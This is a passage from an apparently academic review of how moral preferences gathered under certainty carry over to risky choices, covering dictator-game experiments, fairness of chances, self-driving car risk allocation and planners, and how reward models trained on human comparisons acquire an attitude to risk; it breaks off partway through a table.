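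Olschewski and colleagues suggest that uncertainty makes it easier to act spitefully, because the person choosing can hope that the stranger will be lucky anyway. As evidence, they note that a standard questionnaire about dividing sure sums identified only one competitive person across both experiments. Scores on it only weakly predicted people's choices for the stranger (correlations of 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.32 in the second). However, participants in the second experiment also chose directly whether the stranger should get £4 or £6 for certain, at no cost to themselves, and 17 of the 67 chose £4. So the questionnaire may have missed the spite because of how its questions were framed rather than because its sums were certain.

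The study has two other limits. None of the participants read the odds, so it cannot show whether sampling changed how people chose for the stranger. The decks also contained no rare events, for which the gap in choices about money is largest. Olschewski and colleagues note that almost all earlier research on risky choices for others had used stated probabilities.

### What the format does to moral data

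There is very little direct evidence on moral dilemmas. Hertwig and Wulff list nine areas besides monetary gambles in which researchers have found a description-experience gap. These include medical decisions, consumer choice and causal reasoning, but not moral dilemmas.

Medical gambles are probably the closest substitute. In one study that Wulff and colleagues include, γ for these gambles, estimated with a slightly different formula, was 0.20 when people read the odds and 0.53 when they sampled them. For money, the values were 0.89 and 0.81. People thus overweighted rare medical outcomes in both formats, but far more when they read the odds. The format made little difference for money. This is only one study, but it is a reason to doubt that the gap between formats is the same size for health or lives as for money.

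The missile dilemma would be a good way to test for a moral gap. An experimenter could let people watch simulated launches before they decide whether Bob should fire his rocket, instead of telling them that the missile has a 1% chance of hitting the house. After 20 launches, about four in five viewers would have seen every missile miss. Support for killing the people in the field, already low in Ryazanov and colleagues' study, would presumably fall further. If the uncertain event were the death of the people in the field, the same procedure should increase support for firing the rocket.

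Differences like these would distort any values that researchers infer from the answers. Imagine a survey about whether a hospital should offer an operation with a 1% risk of death or a safe treatment that leaves every patient with a lasting disability. By expected value, the operation is better if death is less than 100 times as bad as the disability. Ann thinks it is 40 times as bad, so she should prefer the operation. But if she reads "1% risk of death" and gives it a weight of 0.055, as the formula for money implies, the risk counts as

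0.055 × 40 = 2.2

disabilities, and she chooses the safe treatment. A researcher who takes the 1% at face value will conclude that Ann considers death more than 100 times as bad. Had she instead seen the hospital's last 20 operations, she would probably have seen no deaths and chosen the operation, and the researcher would have concluded the opposite.

In this case the record gives the right answer, but it would mislead the researcher about Ben, who thinks death is 200 times as bad as the disability. Ben should refuse the operation, and does when he reads the percentage. After seeing a record of 20 operations without a death, he may well accept it. So the researcher would overestimate Ann's concern about death by using the stated percentage and underestimate Ben's by using the record. A much longer record would help with Ben, but if Kopsacheilis's estimates apply here, even people with a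 perfectly accurate record will give the deaths in it too much weight.

Records of near misses are harder still to interpret. If three of the 20 patients almost died, Ann may take those cases as warnings, while Ben may be reassured that all 20 survived. Hertwig and Wulff note that experience is often ambiguous because people have to learn from what could have happened as well as from what did. Ann and Ben could then disagree about the operation even if they had the same values, because they judged the risk differently.

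Giving people both the percentage and the record might not solve the problem, because experience often outweighs description. Nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius despite volcanologists' warnings, and Hertwig and Wulff suggest that this is partly because most of them have never seen it erupt. They also cite an experiment in which a warning influenced people more if it came before they had any safe experiences than if it came after. Respondents who see the 1% first may therefore give different answers from those who see the 20 successful operations first.

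## Generosity and fairness when outcomes are left to chance

Economists have tested whether the people who are most generous under certainty are also the most generous under risk. They asked each participant to share real money with a stranger several times, sometimes in cash and sometimes in chances of winning it. Studies in which different groups read different versions of a dilemma can show whether the average answer changes, but they cannot compare the same person's choices under certainty and risk.

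### Sharing money and sharing chances

The standard test of generosity is the dictator game. One person, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous recipient, who has no say. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would keep everything. When Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues ran a game of this kind in 1986, most people split $20 evenly even though they could have kept $18.

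Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, added chance to the dictator game. They assigned 76 University of Maryland students to be dictators and paired each with another student. Each dictator divided 100 tokens, worth $10 in total, under several rules, without learning any results between decisions. A computer then picked one decision at random for payment.

| Version | What *x* tokens bring the recipient | What the dictator keeps | Average gift | Gave nothing | Gave exactly 50 |
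|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | *x* for sure | 100 − *x* for sure | 21.1 | 50% | 22% |
| Large prize | *x*% chance of 100 | 100 − *x* for sure | 15.6 | 49% | 12% |
| Small prize | 2*x*% chance of 50 | 100 − *x* for sure | 15.4 | 39% | 12% |
| One shared draw | *x*% chance of the only prize, 100 | the remaining chance of that prize | 18.2 | 57% | 16% |
| Two separate draws | *x*% chance of 100 | a separate (100 − *x*)% chance of another 100 | 16.3 | 54% | 16% |

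In every version, giving *x* tokens lowers the dictator's expected payoff by *x* and raises the recipient's by *x*. A dictator who considered only expected payoffs would therefore give the same amount in each version.

Participants gave about a quarter less when their tokens bought a chance of the large prize than when the tokens were worth money. About half gave nothing in either case, so the drop came from smaller gifts. Those who gave anything gave an average of 42 tokens as money and 30 as chances of the prize.

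### Do the same people stay generous?

Olschewski and colleagues, whose participants chose card decks for a stranger, write that there is no correlation across individuals between social preferences under certainty and under risk, but both studies they cite make a narrower claim. If there were no correlation, we couldn't predict how someone treats others when outcomes are uncertain from how they share sure sums, which would be a serious problem for transfer.

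Bolton, Ockenfels and Stauf (2015), in *Social responsibility promotes conservative risk behavior*, found that people were more cautious about risk when their decision also affected a passive second person. Direct tests did not link this caution to the concern for fair distribution that is common under certainty. Bradler (2009), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, had people choose between a sure sum and a coin toss, first for themselves alone and then with consequences for a stranger. Many accepted more risk, or gave up some potential gain, to help a stranger who would otherwise get little or nothing. The results did not suggest that these people showed more social concern under certainty than the others did.

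Failing to find a link does not show that there is none. Both studies also changed the task along with the certainty of the outcomes, since they measured how people take risks that affect someone else. A person's choice between a safe option and a gamble depends on both how much they like gambling and how much they care about the stranger, so their liking for gambling may hide their concern for the stranger.

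Brock and colleagues kept the task the same and found a link between giving under certainty and giving under risk. Among dictators who gave something in at least one version, each extra token given as money was associated with roughly 0.46 more tokens towards the large prize, 0.21 towards the small prize, 0.43 in the shared draw and 0.60 in the separate draws, all statistically significant. When they included only people who gave in both compared versions, the link remained for the shared draw but was no longer significant for the separate draws.

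In a sixth task, being generous did not lower the dictator's expected payoff, because dictators could change only how much risk each person bore. At one extreme, the dictator got a safe 50 while the recipient faced an even chance of 100 or nothing, and at the other, their positions were reversed. Dictators who had given more money tended to choose closer to the middle, where both faced the same gamble.

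The claim that there is no correlation is therefore too strong. How generous people are with money is some guide to how generous they are with chances, even in Olschewski and colleagues' own data, where the correlations were positive but weak. It is a poorer guide to the amount they will give. The recipients' guesses show how easily an observer could go wrong. Brock and colleagues asked recipients what they expected, and for money the average guess was 21.4 tokens, almost exactly right. For the large prize they expected 21.3 and got 15.6. They assumed that dictators would be just as generous when only the recipient bore the risk. (Nobody paid them for accurate guesses.)

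### Risk as an excuse

Envy is one possible reason the dictators gave less. A recipient who wins the large prize ends up with more than a dictator who has given anything away, and some dictators may dislike that. With the small prize, a dictator who keeps at least half never ends up with less than the recipient, but gifts did not recover.

A dictator who gives 50 tokens towards the small prize keeps 50 and makes the recipient certain to win 50, the same result as an even split of money. Seventeen dictators split the money evenly, but only nine gave 50 tokens towards the small prize. Brock and colleagues use a standard formula for how much people dislike inequality to show that someone who cares about fair results, fair chances or a mixture of the two should give the same in both versions. However, the versions differ when a dictator gives fewer than 50 tokens. Someone who gives 25 towards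 the small prize can hope that the recipient will get the full 50, whereas 25 given as money is all the recipient will get.

Economists call this moral wiggle room. It does not always reduce giving, since fewer dictators gave no tokens towards the small prize than gave no money (30 against 38). Even one token gives the recipient some chance of winning, so giving one may be enough to make dictators feel better about keeping the rest.

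A donor might also have an honest reason to give less, if they think a risky gift is worth less to the recipient. *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) distinguishes this reason from an excuse. Participants valued gambles that paid themselves and gambles that paid a charity. When they compared each gamble with sure money for the same recipient, they treated the two kinds of risk very similarly. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they became more averse to the charity's risk and less averse to their own. Both changes made it easier to choose the money for themselves.

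*Risk-taking for others* (2022) reports an experiment in Pisa which suggests that talking with peers can make people less selfish. The decision-maker chose between two gambles on the roll of a die. The fair gamble always paid the decision-maker €6, and it paid the receiver €6 unless the die showed a 1. The selfish gamble paid the decision-maker €16 and the receiver €6 if the die showed a 1, and otherwise paid the decision-maker €6 and the receiver nothing. On average, the selfish gamble paid the decision-maker €1.67 more than the fair one and the receiver €4 less. A receiver who got nothing could not tell whether the decision-maker had chosen selfishly or the fair gamble had turned out badly. People who spent four minutes discussing the choice with others who faced it chose the fair gamble more often than people who spent those minutes thinking alone. The main reason seems to be that they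 came to expect their peers to choose fairly.

Uncertainty about how badly a recipient needs money can increase giving, even though uncertainty about what a gift will achieve can reduce it. In *If the Worst Comes to the Worst*, Engel and Goerg (2015) made the recipient's existing wealth uncertain but kept the gift itself safe. Under most versions of this uncertainty, dictators gave more than they did when the recipient was certain to have the average amount. They were particularly worried that the recipient might go home with nothing.

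If the dictators used the lottery as an excuse to give less, their gifts of money may better reflect what they think is fair. That is a reason for a designer not to copy people's risky choices too closely. The problem should matter less in surveys about strangers, because respondents with nothing to gain don't need an excuse.

### Fair chances or fair results

When one draw decides who wins a single prize, the dictator and the recipient cannot end up equal. If the dictator gives away *x* tickets, the dictator's expected utility is

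(1 − *x*/100) × *u*(dictator wins) + (*x*/100) × *u*(recipient wins).

Every ticket a dictator gives away lowers their own chance of winning and raises the recipient's by the same amount. A dictator who even slightly prefers to win should therefore keep all the tickets, however much they dislike unequal outcomes. This holds even if the dictator distorts the probabilities, as long as each extra ticket increases the weight they give to winning.

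Yet 33 of the 76 dictators gave tickets away, and they gave 42 on average. They seem to have cared about fairness in people's chances beforehand (ex ante) as well as in how things turn out (ex post). *How noise shapes social choice* (2024) points out that expected utility theory allows someone to choose a gamble over all of its possible outcomes only if they are exactly indifferent, but that people in several such experiments often chose equal chances.

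Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *'Give me a chance!' An experiment in social decision under risk*, ran a similar game. Each person decided how to share chances of winning with another player, both when only one of them could win and when each had a separate draw. A substantial fraction shared in both cases, which a concern for results alone cannot explain. They shared less when only one player could win, so a concern for chances alone doesn't explain their choices either. Sharing also fell well short of equality. In *Social decisions under risk. Evidence from the probabilistic dictator game* (2008), a working paper on the same kind of game, people hardly ever equalised the expected payoffs.

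Brock and colleagues also concluded that people care about both chances and results. In a published comment, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) objected that the Maryland data do not rule out that people care only about chances, partly because the most relevant differences were not significant and partly because the argument depends on dictators being risk neutral. The first objection is fair, since gifts in the shared draw were not significantly lower than gifts of money. Krawczyk and Le Lec's own earlier experiment is better evidence that results matter too.

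Gaudeul (2015), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, adapts an example from earlier theorists to separate fairness ex ante from equality of results. One coin toss pays $1 to both of two people or to neither, and another pays $1 to only one of them. Each person has an even chance of winning in both tosses, so they are equally fair ex ante, but only the first guarantees equal results. In Gaudeul's experiment, a significant minority disliked gambles with unequal results, whereas Bolton and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the two people won together or separately.

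A utility function can capture a dislike of unequal outcomes by assigning a lower number to any outcome in which one person has more than the other, but it can less easily capture a concern for fair chances.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug that would do Carla and Dan equal good. The doctor can give it to Carla, give it to Dan or toss a coin. Many people think the toss is best, even if they do not mind who gets the drug. The economist Peter Diamond used a case with this structure in 1967 to object to a theorem that John Harsanyi had proved in 1955. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

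- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- The moral ranking of gambles satisfies those axioms too.
- If everyone affected is indifferent between two gambles, the gambles are morally equally good.

It follows that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities, and that the moral value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Let Carla and Dan have equal weight, and let the drug be worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to Carla is then worth 1 + 0 = 1, and giving it to Dan is worth 0 + 1 = 1. The toss is worth

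0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1,

so all three options are equally good.

Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Dan a chance. The Independence axiom lets us ignore what two gambles share. Diamond was willing to accept it for an individual's own choices but rejected it for society's, because society also cares about how it reaches a result.

This is a deeper problem for transfer than the ship captain's attitude to risk, which a utility function could at least represent. Whatever values a researcher assigns to "Carla gets the drug" and "Dan gets the drug", the value of the toss is an average of the two, so it cannot be higher than both.

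The economist Mark Machina discussed a well-known difficulty for Diamond, using the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. If the doctor's coin favours Carla, Dan could point out that the doctor prefers tossing a coin to giving Carla the drug, and ask for another toss. The doctor would naturally answer that Dan has had his chance. That seems a good answer, but it makes what the doctor should do now depend on what might have happened earlier, which Independence does not allow.

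The philosopher John Broome defended expected utility by describing the outcomes more fully. If the doctor gives the drug directly to Carla, Dan goes without it and is also treated unfairly. If Dan loses a fair toss, he goes without the drug but isn't treated unfairly. Suppose the unfairness is a harm to Dan worth 0.2. Giving the drug directly to Carla is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the toss is still worth 1. The toss is therefore better, which is consistent with both Independence and Harsanyi's sum.

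However, a theorist who may redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any pattern of choices fit the axioms. Broome responded by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, but this requires a moral judgement that the axioms do not supply. Redescription also creates a technical problem, because the axioms apply to every gamble that can be built from the outcomes. One such gamble is certain to produce "Carla wins a fair toss", which is contradictory because a toss that Carla is certain to win is not fair.

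Even if Broome is right, his reply does not help anyone whose data come from ordinary dilemmas with certain outcomes. Respondents would have to know how each outcome came about, but the Moral Machine's pictures show only who dies, not whether the victims had a fair chance of surviving. Suppose a survey asks only whether Carla or Dan should get the drug, and a hospital turns the answers into scores of 1.01 for Carla and 1.00 for Dan. A coin toss between them then scores 1.005. A system that maximises the score will always give the drug to patients like Carla, even if nearly all the respondents would have preferred a toss.

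## Self-driving cars: from crash dilemmas to everyday traffic risk

Researchers first asked the public how self-driving cars should behave when deaths are certain, and later when deaths are only possible, so traffic is a good practical test of whether preferences transfer. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in the United States, mostly about cars that can save pedestrians only by killing their own passengers. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and averaged only 23% when it would save one.

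People were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, participants who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But on a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them was 19, compared with 50 for one that would protect them at all costs.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, yet each buyer has a reason to want a car that does not. A law requiring self-driving cars to minimise casualties might not help. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. The law could therefore increase deaths overall if it kept people in more dangerous, human-driven cars.

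Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that none of these scenarios involved uncertain outcomes. As an example of what they left out, they ask whether a car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, given that the car's passenger is more likely to survive a crash than the motorcyclist.

### Crash dilemmas with probabilities

In 2022, Krügel and his colleague Matthias Uhl published three studies that added probabilities to the trolley problem. Each of the 1,011 participants judged one dilemma. In the standard version, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, 91% would still divert it. Support fell gradually as the chance of escape rose to 20%, 50% and then 80%, when 49% would divert it.

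Krügel concludes that risk changes moral judgments gradually, contrary to the critics who expect a categorical difference. The 1% result is good evidence for this. However, a designer who knew only the answer to the standard version could not have predicted the fall from 92% to 49%.

The last figure makes sense if people care about expected deaths. When the five have an 80% chance of escape, leaving the trolley alone causes 0.2 × 5 = 1 expected death, the same as diverting it. But people who only minimised expected deaths would not have changed their answers at a 50% chance of escape, where leaving the trolley alone causes 2.5 expected deaths and diverting it causes one. This decline may not be a reaction to uncertainty, because Ryazanov and colleagues found that support for killing also falls under certainty when each death saves fewer people. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter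 could compare the 50% version with a dilemma in which diverting the trolley is certain to kill two people and leaving it alone is certain to kill five.

The third study was closer to real driving. An empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road and had to endanger either one road worker or a group of five. The chance of hitting the lone worker was 1%, and the chance of hitting the group was 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. These are the probabilities from the trolley study divided by 100, leaving out the version with a 1% chance of escape. The answers were nearly the same as in the trolley study. When the two chances were equal, 90% favored endangering the lone worker.

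Expected utility theory predicts this result, because dividing both probabilities by 100 does not change which option is better. Prospect theory predicts that more people would choose to endanger the lone worker than to divert the trolley. Under its usual formula for monetary gains, and with value proportional to lives, the danger to the five should count 1.3 times as much as the danger to the one when the probabilities are 20% and 100%, but 2.0 times as much when they are 0.2% and 1%. The test is not decisive, because the formula is unreliable for such small probabilities and the story changed along with the numbers. The result still gives some support to using crash dilemmas to learn about everyday traffic.

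A car must also act when it cannot estimate the probabilities of a collision. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments on this with 1,638 people. In the first, a car could either stay in its lane and brake or swerve, and either could lead to a collision with another road user. Participants' choices and moral judgments varied considerably with the probabilities when these were known, but varied less when they were unknown. Many seemed to regard staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected loss.

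Participants in the second experiment learned that the car had hit someone. Knowing this affected their judgment of the car less if it had stayed in its lane than if it had swerved. This difference would matter to a manufacturer that has to defend its software after a crash.

This preference for a default may be compatible with the bias towards action that Song and colleagues found. In their dilemmas, doing nothing meant that five people would certainly die, whereas braking in lane is itself an action, and one that drivers learn to take in an emergency. The Moral Machine varied whether the car had to swerve, but we cannot tell from its data how much extra risk people would accept to keep a car in its lane.

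### Choosing a position on the road

Most driving decisions do not involve an imminent crash. A car that keeps further from a cycle lane is less likely to hit a cyclist but more likely to hit oncoming traffic. Braking does not avoid this trade-off, because the car has to drive somewhere on the road.

Krügel and Uhl published a second experiment on such choices in 2024. They showed 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, gender and federal state, a picture of a yellow self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right in 99 steps to where they thought it should drive. The closer it came to one of the road users, the more likely it was to hit that one. It could not hit both, and a collision would kill everyone involved. The overall chance of a collision was very small, and smallest when the car was exactly in the middle. Red bars below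 the two road users showed the chance of hitting each one.

Each participant saw one of 29 situations. The other cars carried between one and five people. In some situations a cyclist replaced the car on the right, and in others participants imagined sitting in the yellow car. Where the cars carried unequal numbers of people, Krügel and Uhl also swapped the two sides, so that a preference for the left or the right could not explain the results.

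When both cars carried one person, participants left the yellow car almost exactly in the middle. When one carried more people, they moved the yellow car towards the emptier one, and moved it further as the difference grew. They thus accepted a higher chance of a collision to make the worst collision less likely. Road planners make a similar trade-off when they replace a junction with a roundabout. Krügel reports that roundabouts have more accidents overall but fewer serious ones, because traffic is slower.

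Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Every collision was fatal for everyone involved, so participants had no reason to see the cyclist as more fragile. They may have thought cyclists deserve more room because cyclists put other people at less risk.

Most surprisingly, participants who imagined themselves in the yellow car moved towards the emptier car about as far as those who imagined the yellow car empty, even though the middle was the safest place for them. This held when Krügel and Uhl compared situations with the same number of potential victims, counting the passenger. They infer that people are more altruistic under risk than under certainty, and compare this to how someone may enter a burning building to save a child if there is a chance of getting out alive.

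Participants probably realised that they were accepting more danger, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result. Krügel and Uhl checked this with 108 people from the original sample. One group had to place the yellow car where they, as its passenger, were least likely to be in a collision, and on average they put it exactly in the middle. In the other group, 50 of 57 picked the safer of two pictures. When everyone then answered the question in words, 92% got it right.

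The inference about altruism is weaker, because the two kinds of study involve very different sacrifices. Suppose the yellow car is between a car carrying five people and a car carrying one, and the chance of hitting each falls exponentially, at the same rate, as the yellow car moves away from it. If *m* and *n* are the weighted numbers of deaths in a collision with the fuller and the emptier car, the best shift from the middle is proportional to ln(*m*/*n*). An observer who imagines the yellow car empty would use ln(5/1), while a passenger who values their own life as much as ten others would use ln(15/11).

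| How passengers value their own life | Best shift, compared with an observer's | Increase in their own risk of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else matters | 0% | 0% |
| As much as ten other lives | 19% | 1% |
| As much as one other life | 68% | 15% |

The passenger in the middle row would refuse to die for nine pedestrians but would still move away from the fuller car, since a small shift from the middle adds almost nothing to their own danger. So participants' moving away from the fuller car does not show that risk makes people more altruistic. How far they moved is better evidence, because this passenger should have moved much less than an observer. Krügel and Uhl found no significant difference between the distances passengers and observers moved.

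The studies also asked different questions. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive. In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, people were willing to say that a car should sacrifice them, but showed self-interest when asked what they would buy. Krügel and Uhl's German participants might also have shown more self-interest if they had been choosing a car to buy.

The risk was also imaginary, so participants could be generous without giving anything up. Krügel and Uhl call for a replication in which participants lose real money whenever "their" car crashes. This would test whether participants really identified with the passenger.

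*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of only minimising the probability, and how they did this hardly differed between countries. No country's participants gave cyclists more room than their greater vulnerability would justify. The social dilemma disappeared in everyday traffic situations in all eight countries.

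Krügel and Uhl conclude that the world could agree more easily on how cars should manage risk than on how they should crash. That may be right, but their results and the Moral Machine's concern different disagreements. The Moral Machine also found that people around the world strongly prefer to save more lives, and some of its clearest cultural differences were in how strongly people favour the young. Even if people agreed on how to balance probability and severity, they could still disagree about whether a car should give a child more room than a pensioner.

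### Statistical trolleys

Defenders of crash dilemmas can reply that small risks add up. Krügel and Uhl credit this argument to *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019). If a traffic situation occurs a million times, some collisions are unavoidable, and the cars' programming influences who will be in them. The designer then faces a "statistical trolley", a choice between groups of victims who will almost certainly exist, though nobody yet knows who they are.

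Suppose self-driving cars pass a million sets of roadworks like those in the 2022 study. If they always endanger the lone worker, with a 1% chance of a fatal accident each time, about 10,000 people will die. If they always endanger the group of five, with a 0.5% chance, there will be about 5,000 accidents and 25,000 deaths. Chance will rarely change either total by more than about 4%. The choice for the whole fleet is therefore close to a dilemma with certain outcomes, even though most individual trips end safely.

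The 2022 results support part of this argument. People gave nearly the same answers when Krügel and Uhl divided the probabilities by 100, so the low probability of each accident does not seem to matter much in itself.

But the argument does not make existing dilemmas a sufficient guide, because they usually compare the wrong numbers of deaths. The roadworks example corresponds to a choice between 10,000 and 25,000 deaths or, in the same ratio, two and five, whereas the standard dilemma is a choice between one and five. A designer has to know the probabilities before working out which certain-outcome dilemma to put to the public. Krügel and Uhl make the related objection that trolley problems treat a collision as certain and so leave out the trade-off between probability and severity.

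Adding up the deaths also hides how the risk falls on individuals. A total of 10,000 deaths could come from exposing a million people to a 1% risk or from exposing 10,000 people to certain death. Anyone who cares about fair chances, like Diamond, may think the second is worse. If the difference between Bonnefon and colleagues' car buyers and the passengers in the German study is real, ordinary people also distinguish between a certain sacrifice and a slightly higher risk. And Meder and colleagues' participants sometimes preferred the car to stay in its lane even when swerving had a lower expected loss, so the fleet's total would not predict their answers. (Whether to assess choices singly or in aggregate is a problem that Thoma has also examined.)

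Other defences of crash dilemmas do not depend on large numbers. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that the difference between certainty and risk is "not a fundamental distinction" for two reasons. It can help to decide what to do under certainty before considering a similar case with risk, and philosophers can easily write trolley-style cases that include probabilities.

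In one of Berkey's own cases, a bus on a cliff road has swerved into the path of a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance that the bus will go over the cliff and kill all 31 people aboard. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely. Staying in the lane causes about 28 expected deaths, and hitting the wall causes at most about 0.4. The difference is so large that people with almost any reasonable attitude to risk would choose the wall, so the answer to a version with certain outcomes (31 deaths or one) would transfer. Such an answer would be less helpful in a case like the roadworks, where the expected deaths are close.

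Keeling (2019) gives a more careful defence in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, responding to the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, two of the critics who see a categorical difference. He separates a car's decision into a utility function and a rule for combining utilities with probabilities. He argues that trolley problems bear only on the utility function. They help to show which features of an outcome matter, and this has to be settled with or without risk.

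In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a self-driving car could save the crowd by accelerating into him and killing him. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do this. Most people would presumably allow the car to brake instead. Even without probabilities, this judgement suggests that killing someone and letting people die differ morally, and that a car's utility function should reflect the difference.

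This is a convincing reason not to discard the dilemmas. But knowing which features matter is not enough to determine the cardinal utilities that Keeling's model needs, or how to combine them with probabilities, which he treats as an additional problem. Like Broome, he allows outcomes to include facts about how they came about, but the usual crash dilemmas leave those facts out.

### How planners encode risk

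A self-driving car's planner, the software that steers it, has to compare manoeuvres many times during a trip. In patents that Krügel discusses, Google and later Waymo describe a car that assigns a penalty to each bad event and chooses the manoeuvre with the best expected value. This rule is risk neutral with respect to whatever penalties the company chooses. Another Google patent describes a car that moves away from a truck for its own safety, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side.

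Goodall points out that if self-driving cars positioned themselves this way over millions of miles, truck drivers could have slightly fewer crashes, and people in smaller, cheaper cars might have more. He does not think such positioning is necessarily unethical, but he wants companies to justify it morally. Berkey has a similar concern about cars that put their own occupants first. Early owners will probably be wealthy, so the extra danger would fall mainly on poorer people in ordinary cars.

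Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a planner that takes account of the distribution of risk. It generates many possible paths and estimates, for each road user on each path, the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, and deliberately ignores age and gender. A person's risk is the probability times the harm. The planner then applies five principles:

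- Overall risk: lower the average risk across all road users.
- Equality: reduce the differences in risk between them.
- Priority for the worst-off: reduce the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability.
- Responsibility: give somewhat less weight to the risk of people who cause the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, but never ignore it.
- Maximum acceptable risk: avoid any path above a set limit if another is available.

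The first four principles contribute to a single cost:

risk cost = *w*₁ × (average risk − discount for responsibility) + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × greatest harm.

The planner normally scores each path on risk, slow progress and discomfort, and chooses the one with the lowest total. If every path is above the limit, it scores them on risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to social consensus and suggest studying what road users want. Standard crash dilemmas would not help much with this. The table applies two of the principles to the trolley problem and the roadworks, assuming that a collision kills everyone involved, that nobody is responsible for the danger, and that only these six people are present. The greatest harm is death in every case, so the third term never affects the choice.

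| Chance of death for the one and for each of the five | Average risk: endanger the one / the five | Average difference in risk: endanger the one / the five |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 16.7% / 83.3% | 33.3% / 33.3% |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.17% / 0.42% | 0.33% / 0.17% |
| 1% and 0.2% | 0.17% / 0.17% | 0.33% / 0.07% |

In the top row, the options differ only in average risk. A planner that gives any weight to overall risk will sacrifice the one, whatever weight it gives equality, so even 40 million answers to this dilemma would not reveal how much people care about equality. In the middle row, the choice depends on the weights. With equal weights, the planner endangers the one, because that option has the lower weighted total (0.50 against 0.58). If equality counts twice as much as overall risk, endangering the five has the lower total (0.75 against 0.83). In the bottom row, any weight on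 equality makes the planner endanger the five, while Krügel and Uhl's participants were about evenly split.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, leaving out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it increased the risk to the car. In the simulated accidents, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with either planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy partly to the small number of accidents and partly to inaccuracies in their risk model.

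*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Compared with a planner that accounted only for the risk to its own vehicle, one that accounted for everyone's risk slightly increased the risk to its own vehicle and greatly reduced the risk to others. If the German participants answered sincerely, passengers would accept this trade-off.

Koopman and Widen, who write about safety standards for self-driving cars, argue that a car that lowers total risk is still not acceptably safe if it shifts risk onto vulnerable groups or drives negligently. To avoid both, a company may have to accept a somewhat higher total risk.

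Each of these planners still needs a rule for how much weight to give a risk as its probability rises. Goodall suggests a curve that rises ever more steeply as death becomes more likely. This fits Ryazanov and colleagues' finding that people objected most to an increase in risk that made death certain. Such a curve is almost straight near zero, so it would make little difference among small everyday risks. But it would give one certain death far more weight than a hundred separate 1% risks of death, even though both result in one death on average.

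## What training on such data puts into a model

The designers of a car's planner have to decide how much a risk counts. A system trained on people's comparisons also ends up with some attitude to risk, even if nobody chose it. That attitude can depend partly on how much the people who made the comparisons agreed with each other.

### How agreement turns into an attitude to risk

A reward model gives each outcome a number, its reward *r*. Developers usually assume that the probability of someone preferring outcome A to outcome B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

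*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model (1952). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead in reward grows. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula fits people's answers as well as possible. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the common approach. If a share *s* of people prefer A, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)).

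Suppose developers apply this to the ship's captain, who can save 45 people for sure or take a 90% chance of saving all 50. They ask many people to compare numbers of survivors, always with certain outcomes, and set *r*(0) to zero. If 99% prefer saving 45 people to saving none, *r*(45) is ln 99 ≈ 4.60. If 90% prefer saving 50 to saving 45, *r*(50) is 4.60 + ln 9 ≈ 6.79. A system that maximises expected reward then compares the sure 4.60 with

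0.9 × 6.79 ≈ 6.11,

and takes the gamble. If only 60% prefer 50 to 45, *r*(50) is about 5.00, the gamble is worth 4.50, and the system chooses the sure rescue.

| Share preferring 50 saved to 45 | *r*(50) | Expected reward of the gamble (sure rescue: 4.60) | Choice | Chance of saving all 50 that would match the sure 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.00 | 4.50 | sure rescue | 92% |
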